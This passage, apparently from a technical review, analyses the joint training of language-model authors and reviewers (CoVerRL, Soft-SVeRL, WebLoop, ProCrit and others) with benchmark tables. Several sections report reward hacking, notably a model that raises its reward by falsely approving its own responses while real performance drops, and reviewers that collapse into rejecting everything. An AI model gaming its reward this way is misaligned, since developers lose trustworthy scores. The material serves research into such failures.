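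The reward also depends on the judge's opinion. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 rescore four critiques and their revisions for each of 200 assignments. It shared a top choice with the original judge on 89.5% of the assignments, although ties for first place make this more likely. When both judges preferred one of two candidates, they chose the same one 77.9% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

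### The two updates

The reviewer and the author both started as Qwen3-8B. The reviewer wrote four critiques of each draft, and the author revised the draft once for each critique. As with reviewers trained alone, GRPO then made critiques more probable if their TAISCORE was above the average of the four and less probable if it was below.

The author learned by DPO. For each new assignment it wrote a draft y₀ and, with the updated reviewer's critique, a revision y₁. A judge that couldn't see the critique compared the two, and the researchers kept only pairs in which it preferred the revision. They then minimised the average of:

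−log σ(β · Δ), where Δ = log[π(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x)] − log[π(y₀|x) / π_ref(y₀|x)]

Here x is the assignment, π is the author in training, π_ref is a frozen copy of it from before the update, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Δ measures how much more the update raised the probability of the revision than of the draft. The strength β was 0.1.

Because the critique doesn't appear in this formula, the author learns to write in its first draft what it would otherwise have written after criticism. It gets no practice at telling good critiques from bad ones, so this kind of joint training doesn't directly lower the capitulation rate.

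The researchers alternated the two updates for three rounds, using 2,000 assignments for the reviewer and 2,000 pairs for the author in each round. In the other versions, they trained each model once, using the same total number of assignments and pairs.

### How much alternation added

The table shows the trained author's scores on WritingBench, on a HelloBench test of long creative texts, and on DeepResearch-Gym, where the score is the share of key points that a research report covers.

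| Source of the critiques used to train the author | WritingBench | HelloBench | DeepResearch-Gym |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained author) | 72.33 | 39.1 | 71.9% |
| Untrained 120B reviewer | 75.41 | 50.9 | 73.5% |
| 8B reviewer rewarded for critique quality | 75.18 | 49.8 | 74.2% |
| 8B reviewer rewarded for better revisions | 75.63 | 45.1 | 74.4% |
| 8B reviewer trained with TAISCORE | 75.96 | 53.8 | 75.2% |
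| The same, with both models trained in alternation | 76.72 | 54.6 | 76.1% |

These scores are for answers the author writes alone. The untrained author scored 72.33, as did its unrevised drafts in another test. The reviewer is used only during training, as a teacher.

Alternation produced the best WritingBench score, but 3.63 of the 4.39 points gained came before it. Using an untrained reviewer gained 3.08 points, training a much smaller reviewer added 0.55, and alternation added the remaining 0.76. Criticism may account for little of the 3.08-point gain, because the comparison doesn't include an author trained on revisions made without a critique.

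The last 0.76 points are also hard to attribute to updating the reviewer. With alternation, the next round's pairs came from the improved author after each round, while in the single-stage version all 6,000 pairs came from the original author. Training on up-to-date examples of its own work might have helped the author even with a fixed reviewer. Separating the two effects would require a version with three rounds of author updates and no further reviewer updates.

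Repeated generation from the same trained model changed the WritingBench score by only about 0.1 points, but that doesn't show how much the score would change with a second training run. HelloBench scores varied by about 2 points between repetitions, so the 0.8-point gain from alternation there could be noise. The gain was also modest in earlier work by Estornell and colleagues, where a second round of training for authors and reviewers raised average accuracy by 1.3 points, nearly all of it from one of three models.

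The trained reviewer's value is clearer when the author revises a draft before it has been trained. In the earlier test that used critiques of other texts as a control, the TAISCORE reviewer added 1.8 points to what the author gained by revising without a critique, and the 120B reviewer added only 0.5. After the author was trained, the gap between the two reviewers shrank from 1.29 points to 0.55. The filter probably explains this, because it discards any revision that the judge doesn't prefer to the draft, including most of those that a poor critique made worse.

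### Judges and human readers

All of these scores come from judge models, and a model that learns to score well with one judge can score well with another without writing better. The researchers therefore asked three university students to compare answers to 50 WritingBench assignments without knowing which system had written each answer.

| Comparison | Preferred the first | Tie | Preferred the second |
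|---|---|---|---|
| TAISCORE against the untrained author | 42 | 5 | 3 |
| TAISCORE against the 120B reviewer | 35 | 7 | 7 |
| Alternation against TAISCORE alone | 36 | 8 | 5 |

Each figure counts majority decisions, and the last two rows omit one assignment on which no two students agreed. The preference for alternation is too strong to be chance. A difference of 0.76 points on WritingBench produced a vote almost as lopsided as one of 3.63 points, so the judge's scale is a poor guide to how much improvement readers notice. The students chose the answer that fulfilled the assignment better overall and did not check facts. Their votes also can't show whether the reviewer raised fewer false objections.

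### One turn each in ProCrit

*ProCrit* applies alternating training to a task with known answers, deciding whether a picture and its caption are sarcastic. Its author and reviewer are separate 7-billion-parameter models. The reviewer gains a point when its feedback leads to a corrected answer and loses one when a correct answer becomes wrong. It is also rewarded for scoring correct drafts high and wrong ones low. The author's revisions carry the same bonus and penalty, so both models are penalized when the author abandons a correct answer after feedback. After fine-tuning both models, the researchers trained the reviewer with the author frozen, then the author with the reviewer frozen. They did this only once, so the reviewer was never trained with the final version of the author.

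On the main test, MMSD2.0, the finished author's drafts had an F1 score of 81.1, which fell to 75.9 when it revised them without feedback. Revising with feedback raised the score to 81.5 when the reviewer had only been fine-tuned, and to 83.1 when the reviewer was fully trained. Review helped more before the author's last stage of training, when it raised F1 from 78.1 to 82.3. The gain from review therefore fell from 4.2 points to 2.0, or from 19% to 11% of the shortfall from a perfect score. An older version of the test shows the same decline. A stale reviewer would produce this decline, although the remaining errors may also have been harder. On posts from Reddit, which neither model had seen in training, review lowered F1 from 84.8 to 83.7. The task is also unusually favorable to a reviewer, because it has only two possible answers, so a valid objection to one reveals that the other is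 correct.

The researchers say that alternating between the two models avoids the instability of training both at once, but they didn't test simultaneous training. Removing individual parts of the reward usually lowered performance by a point or less. With about 2,400 test items and no repeated training runs, those differences are too small to rank the parts by importance.

### WebLoop's separate rewards for three roles

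WebLoop comes close to the opposite approach. It updates drafting, reviewing and revising together, and a single shared model plays all three roles. It belongs here for its method of assigning credit, which would work equally well with separate models. The reviewer must say whether the page meets each requirement, and browser tests supply the truth. Its reward for diagnosis is:

D = share of failed requirements it identifies + share of met requirements it approves − 1

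For individual requirements, this reward is the detection rate minus the false-objection rate, d − f. A reviewer that always objects or always approves scores zero, however many requirements the page fails, unless it fails all or none of them. In those two cases, giving the same verdict on every requirement can still earn the maximum reward. The reward therefore removes most of the incentive to learn how common errors are in the training drafts, which rewarding every correct verdict equally would create.

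For the first 15 updates, the reviewer's reward is D alone. After that it is H + 0.2 · D, where H is the average improvement over three revisions. The researchers compare each role's outputs only with others produced in the same situation, so they never compare a critique with a web page. In the table, the first test measures how fully a page meets its requirements, and the second measures accuracy on 647 checks of working websites.

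| Training of Qwen3.5-9B | WebRise | WebGen-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None, draft only | 30.2 | 23.5% |
| None, with review | 32.8 | 31.1% |
| Reviewer only (Critique-RL) | 33.8 | 28.5% |
| Drafting only, no review | 36.9 | 23.0% |
| Drafting and revising, no reviewer | 40.0 | 26.7% |
| Drafting first, then reviewing and revising | 40.1 | 36.1% |
| All three together | 41.5 | 38.9% |

The reviewer's benefit differed between the two tests. Without a reviewer, the model came within 1.5 points of the best score on WebRise, which uses the same kind of browser test as the training. On WebGen-Bench, the reviewer added about 12 points. Training only the reviewer helped little on WebRise and lowered the score on WebGen-Bench.

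Training all three roles together beat training them in sequence by 1.4 and 2.8 points. This doesn't show how well alternating between roles would work, because the sequential version never returned to training drafting after the reviewer had been trained. The timing of the reviewer's two rewards also mattered. Using both from the start scored 39.5% and 33.2%, lower than the two-step schedule on both tests.

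WebLoop prompts the reviewer to assume that every requirement is broken until the code proves otherwise, and the author to delete and rewrite every feature the reviewer flags. This leaves the author little room to resist false objections, so protection against them has to come almost entirely from the reviewer's training. On the chat page, the author's rewrite preserved a working feature only by luck.

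### Private conventions

Two models that learn only from each other can develop habits that don't work with other models. The reviewer may learn that a vague remark is enough to make this author recheck the right step. The author may learn that this reviewer is nearly always right and stop checking its critiques. Both habits raise the reward without making the critiques more truthful or the author better at judging them.

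Suppose an author has trained with a reviewer whose objections are valid 80% of the time, and has learned to give in readily, with a capitulation rate of 90% and a repair rate of 60%. For every 100 objections, the pair repairs 48 wrong drafts and spoils 18 correct ones, a gain of 30. If the same author is then paired with a reviewer whose objections are valid 40% of the time, and the author's rates don't change, the new pair repairs 24 drafts and spoils 54, a loss of 30 that no one could have foreseen from the original pair's results.

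Of these four studies, *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* tests new partners most directly. In its matching experiment, the researchers trained three copies of the same 8-billion-parameter reviewer, each with a different author, then used each copy to train the Qwen3-8B author.

| Author the reviewer trained with | Gain for Qwen3-8B on WritingBench | Final score |
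|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B itself | 3.63 points | 75.96 |
| Qwen3-4B, a smaller relative | 2.75 points | 75.08 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, from another family | 2.29 points | 74.62 |

The reviewers still helped an unfamiliar author, which is evidence against their feedback being a purely private code. But both mismatched reviewers did worse than the untrained 120B reviewer, which had brought the same author to 75.41. So the small trained reviewer lost its advantage over the large untrained one when paired with a different author.

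The experiment can't establish that matching was the cause, because the reviewer that did best had also trained with the strongest author and may simply have become a better reviewer. To separate these explanations, the researchers would need to pair all three reviewers with all three authors. Matching would explain the result if each reviewer did best with its own author, but not if the same reviewer did best with every author. The reviewers had also trained with fixed authors, so the result is weak evidence about pairs that have adapted to each other over several rounds.

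The other studies come less close. Yang and colleagues tested their reviewer with two versions of one author, but their main experiments always pair the author that trained on critiques with the reviewer that wrote them. The ProCrit experiments test the reviewer before and after its final training, but they don't include an outside partner. WebLoop tests models saved at different points, but they all come from a single training run and could share the same conventions. The separately trained reviewers discussed earlier sometimes helped new authors and sometimes misled them, even without joint training to encourage private habits.

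A developer can make such habits less useful by changing partners during training. The author could receive critiques from older versions of the reviewer and from unrelated models, including some false critiques, and the reviewer could critique the work of several authors. This would probably reduce accuracy somewhat with the usual partner, because a habit that suits one model may not suit the rest. To measure the benefit, the developer has to keep at least one author and one reviewer out of training and test the finished models with them.

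## Training one model to fill both roles

A developer can also train a single model to both write and review drafts, with instructions that tell it which role to take. The developer then has only one set of weights (the numbers a model learns in training) to store and update, and the reviewer is never an older version than the author. But training the model for one role also changes how it performs the other. Learning to review, for example, may improve its drafts or make them worse.

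### What carries over between roles

Skill seems to transfer better from judging to solving than from solving to judging. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, models trained only to judge solutions also became better at solving problems, but models trained only to solve problems gained little as judges. This suggests that training a model to review can make its drafts more accurate. It doesn't show that revisions would be more successful, because the models gave verdicts without critiques.

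In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in programming, using tests to decide which solutions were correct. They trained two versions of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, each with eight outputs per problem. The ordinary version used all eight to write solutions. The joint version used four to write solutions and four to compare pairs of those solutions, scoring each solution from 1 to 10. Although the joint version had half as many solutions to learn from, its first attempts were more accurate than the ordinary version's by 2.9 and 2.7 percentage points on two editions of LiveCodeBench and by 8.7 points on CodeContests.

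A model that fills both roles can also make the same error in both. *CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model had to find the angle between two lines in space. In its draft, the model got a sign wrong in the direction of the second line, calculated an angle of about 115°, and then answered 120°. The correct angle is 90°. When the same model reviewed the draft, it repeated the sign error and objected only because 120° didn't match the calculation. It was right to reject the answer, but an author that corrected only the mismatch would still get the wrong angle.

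### Using majority votes as an answer key

CoVerRL trains both roles on mathematics problems without known answers. It builds on test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which has a model solve each problem many times and rewards the solutions that reach the most common answer.

Voting can give many solutions the right reward even when the most common answer is wrong. Suppose 12 of 32 solutions share a wrong answer, 4 are correct, and the other 16 have various wrong answers. Those 16 correctly get zero reward, so half of the rewards are correct. But training makes the model give the same answer more often. If 30 solutions share the wrong answer and the other two are also wrong, only two rewards are correct. In a TTRL run with Qwen3-1.7B, the share of correct rewards fell from about 95% to 80%.

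CoVerRL uses the reviewer to catch some of these wrong majorities:

1. The author writes 32 solutions, and the most common answer becomes the provisional truth.
2. The reviewer checks up to eight solutions with that answer. Unless it approves more than half of them, the method skips the problem.
3. The reviewer gives the same number of verdicts on a solution with the rarest answer, which the method treats as wrong.
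4. After each objection, the author writes six revisions.
5. A joint update rewards solutions and revisions that match the majority answer, and verdicts that approve it or reject the rarest one.

The fourth step gives the author practice with both kinds of objection. The author earns its reward by returning to the majority answer if the reviewer objected to it, or by changing to the majority answer if the reviewer objected to the rarest one. This resembles the balanced training described earlier, except that the provisional truth can be wrong.

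Pan and colleagues tested three small models on three sets of mathematics problems and on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Self-review lowered average accuracy by 0 to 0.6 points in models trained with TTRL, but raised it by about 2 points in every model trained with CoVerRL. The CoVerRL models' first answers were also 2.7 to 3.8 points more accurate than those of the TTRL models.

Before training, the two Qwen models approved almost everything when they reviewed their own drafts. On AIME 2024 problems, 3.8% of Qwen3-1.7B's drafts were correct, and the model gave the right verdict on 11.7% of all its drafts. It therefore detected only 8% to 12% of the wrong drafts, depending on its false-objection rate. After training, 9.8% of its drafts were correct and it gave the right verdict on 48.9% of all drafts, so it detected between 43% and 54% of the wrong ones. On the easier MATH-500,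 the same arithmetic gives a false-objection rate of at most 27% after training. The third model, Llama-3.2-3B, was less lenient and rejected more than half of its AIME 2024 drafts even before training.

During training, the share of wrong samples that the second step's filter removed rose from about 22% to nearly 50%, while the share of correct samples it removed stayed at 5%. The filter uses a vote among several verdicts, so these figures aren't the error rates of a single review. Even at its best, the filter let through about half of the wrong samples, as one would expect if the reviewer shares many of the author's misconceptions.

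### What happens when one role stops learning

Pan and colleagues removed parts of the method in turn, using Qwen3-1.7B. Each cell shows the accuracy of answers before and after any revision. The mathematics column averages the three sets of problems.

| Version | Mathematics | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| TTRL | 33.8% → 33.7% | 30.9% → 30.7% |
| CoVerRL | 38.3% → 40.4% | 32.9% → 33.6% |
| No filter | 36.3% → 39.2% | 29.6% → 29.4% |
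| Frozen reviewer | 34.8% → 34.9% | 29.1% → 29.3% |
| No revision training | 36.4% → 37.1% | 31.0% → 25.4% |

With a frozen reviewer, revision was almost useless, probably because the reviewer rarely objected. First answers also fell back to roughly the TTRL level.

When the model was trained to review but not to revise, self-review lowered its GPQA accuracy from 31.0% to 25.4%. To lose 5.6 points, it must have spoiled at least 18% of its correct drafts, even if it fixed no incorrect ones. The mathematics scores held up much better, which suggests that a reviewer trained on one subject can be especially harmful in another when the author hasn't been trained to revise.

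The version without the filter also helps to separate the effect of transfer from that of better labels. Like TTRL, it accepts every majority answer, but its first answers were on average 1.5 points more accurate than TTRL's across the four test sets, compared with 3.8 points for the full method. Practice at judging and revising may therefore explain some of the improvement in first answers, although the TTRL run also used somewhat different training settings.

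### How a reviewer came to reject everything

Pan and colleagues also combined TTRL's majority votes with PAG, an existing method that trains one model to check its own answers and revise those it judges wrong. When they trained Llama-3.2-3B this way, the reviewer came to reject nearly every solution, right or wrong, so its false-objection and detection rates both approached 100%. Final accuracy fell from about 45% to almost zero, and the accuracy of first answers then collapsed too.

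Constant objections can't cause such a loss by themselves, because an author that ignored them would have kept its correct answers. The author must also have started abandoning those answers or stopped writing readable ones. When the two roles share weights, training that damages one can quickly damage the other.

Pan and colleagues blame the mix of training examples. Solutions that reach the majority answer tend to look alike, while wrong solutions vary widely, so the reviewer learned the features of wrong solutions and could no longer recognise correct ones. To counter this, CoVerRL trains on equal numbers of verdicts about majority and rare answers, so a reviewer that always objects earns only half of the available reward.

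Balance also directs training toward the reviewer's weaker side. With GRPO, the strength of the push toward the right verdict is proportional to:

√[p(1 − p)]

Here p is the share of verdicts in a group that are already right. If the reviewer approves 95% of correct answers but rejects only 50% of wrong ones, the push is 0.22 for correct answers and 0.50 for wrong ones, so training mainly targets its detection of errors. But if the reviewer already rejects every correct answer, p is zero for those answers and so is the push. Balance can therefore help prevent a collapse but can't reverse a complete one.

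The filter would also protect training if the reviewer started to reject most majority answers, because CoVerRL would skip those problems. But CoVerRL also skips a problem when the reviewer wrongly rejects a correct answer in most of its checks, so the reviewer never learns from some of its worst false objections.

The experiment doesn't prove that balancing the examples prevented the collapse. The version that collapsed also lacked the filter and used a different reinforcement-learning algorithm, PPO, which trains an additional model to predict rewards. To isolate the effect of balance, the researchers would have to change only the mix of examples.

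### When the author's reward is its own approval

In CoVerRL, the reviewer can't increase the author's reward by approving a solution, because that reward depends on the majority answer. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) studied a system without this separation. The system trains a model to follow instructions by turning each request into a checklist. For a request to write three bullet points about Paris without the word "travel", the reviewer would answer yes or no to questions about the number of points, the subject and the forbidden word. The author's reward rises with the number of yes answers.

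If a response breaks one of these rules, the model can increase its reward by writing a better response or by wrongly answering yes as the reviewer. Ordinary training doesn't favor the first. The reviewer is also likely to be overconfident about the mistakes the author tends to make. Without safeguards, the score on IFEval, a test whose instructions a program can check, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% over 400 training steps, while the reward went up.

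Dash and colleagues added two safeguards. One was to train the reviewer on checklist items with known answers, to give its judgement a reference outside the model. They also added items from the author's recent responses when repeated verdicts largely agreed, labelling an item "yes" if at least 75% of its verdicts were yes and "no" if at most 37.5% were. They left the items in between out of this training.

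The other safeguard penalises yes answers. When a response fails at least one item on its checklist, the penalty applies to every item on that checklist that received any yes answers. This counters the drift towards approval, but it can also penalise correct approvals. A smaller penalty worked better than a larger one.

| Safeguards | IFEval after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Known answers, larger penalty, 3 verdicts per item | 74.8% |
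| The same, with a smaller penalty | 75.6% |
| Recent responses added | 76.3% |
| 8 verdicts per item | 77.0% |

IFEval has only 541 prompts, so the differences between neighbouring rows could be noise. These runs were also much shorter than the one that collapsed, so they don't show that the safeguards would hold for 400 steps.

A separate frozen copy of the starting model was safe as a reviewer but didn't help the author model, which scored 73.8% after 200 steps, almost exactly its starting score. With the larger gpt-oss-20b as the reviewer, the author model scored 82.4%. Sharing weights removes the need for a second model, but a developer who can use a stronger separate reviewer will probably get better results with it.

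### Updating the reviewer as the author improves

*Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2026) compared a jointly trained reviewer with a frozen one. Its method also uses majority votes, but relies on the reviewer only where the reviewer is likely to help. If at least 60% of the solutions agree, the majority answer trains both roles. If 40% to 60% agree, it trains only the author. Below 40%, the reviewer tests each of the five most common answers eight times. The method then takes the most common answer that passes more than half of its tests, or skips the problem if none does.

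The reviewer receives the proposed answer but not the solution, and checks the answer by substituting it into the problem. It therefore can't copy a sign error from the solution, although it may make the same error independently.

| Reviewer | AIME 2025, one attempt | AIME 2025, any of 16 attempts correct | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 9.8% | 28.8% | more than 35% |
| Trained jointly | 18.2% | 47.0% | close to 0% |

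AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, but joint training also did better on the other four benchmarks in the comparison. The figures for wrong verdicts combine false objections with approvals of wrong answers. During training, the reviewer tests three or five different answers to each problem, and at most one can be correct, so a reviewer that rejected everything would be wrong at most a third of the time. If the figures cover these answers, the frozen reviewer did worse than that.

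The near-zero figure warrants more caution because, on difficult problems, the reviewer's own approvals help choose the provisional answer. If Li and colleagues scored the reviewer's verdicts against those answers, some of its apparent accuracy is agreement with itself.

They also penalised approving a wrong answer more heavily than rejecting a correct one. The false-positive ratio fell to about 0.6, whereas it stayed higher under equal penalties. If this ratio is the share of wrong answers that the reviewer approved, the reviewer caught only about 40% of them, which is hard to reconcile with almost no wrong verdicts. The ratio could instead be the share of wrong verdicts that approved a wrong answer.

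Penalizing false approvals more heavily makes sense when the reviewer chooses training labels, because a false approval trains the author on a wrong answer, while a false objection usually just removes one problem from the training data. In a review loop, a false objection can lead the author to replace a correct draft with a wrong one. A developer who reused this reviewer in a loop would probably have to make it less strict.

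Singh and colleagues tested a milder form of staleness. Both reviewers kept learning, but one judged the model's latest solutions and the other judged solutions the model had written before training. The reviewer with current solutions did better on all three programming benchmarks, so updating a reviewer's weights isn't enough if its examples are out of date.

Joint training produced two other kinds of collapse in Singh and colleagues' experiments. In one, the reviewer gave every solution a middling score. Such a score never earns more on average than the better of the two extreme scores, but it avoids large errors. The researchers stopped this by rewarding a score only if it was within 0.2 of the truth on a scale from 0 to 1. In the other, the author could drift towards empty programs, which the reviewer could easily reject, so they trained the reviewer only on pairs with at least one correct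 solution.

### Verdicts and critiques

Only CoVerRL tests a full review loop. Its reviewer must name the wrong step and explain the mistake, and the author sees this critique before revising. The other three systems use verdicts or scores to choose solutions or calculate rewards. Their reviewers could also select which drafts to revise in a loop, and so determine the loop's false-objection and detection rates. But their experiments don't test how an author responds to a reviewer's objections, so they provide no evidence about capitulation or repair.

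Even in CoVerRL, the reward for reviewing depends only on the verdict, so a useless explanation gets the same reward as a good one. When Pan and colleagues turned off the model's extended reasoning, its reviews shrank from over 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) to almost nothing within 100 training steps. Often they were just "The answer is correct" or "The answer is wrong". The model's verdicts were also less accurate than with extended reasoning on.

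A checklist is a compromise, since each "no" at least identifies a requirement for the author to fix. It may also reduce false objections. gpt-oss-20b rejected 52% of the responses that met every requirement when it judged them as a whole, but only 13% of the requirements that had been met when it judged each one separately. The rates aren't directly comparable, because a response with two requirements has two chances of a false objection. If those errors were independent, the reviewer would wrongly object to 24% of such responses, still less than half the rate for whole responses. Some of the difference may also come from the reviewer judging content that the checking program ignores.

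CoVerRL could reward useful critiques without generating more text, because the author already writes six revisions after each objection. The share of these revisions that reach the majority answer could serve as an outcome reward for the critique, alongside the reward for the verdict. This would combine CoVerRL with the reward design in Critique-RL. But when the majority is wrong, it would also reward the reviewer for persuading the author to abandon a correct answer.
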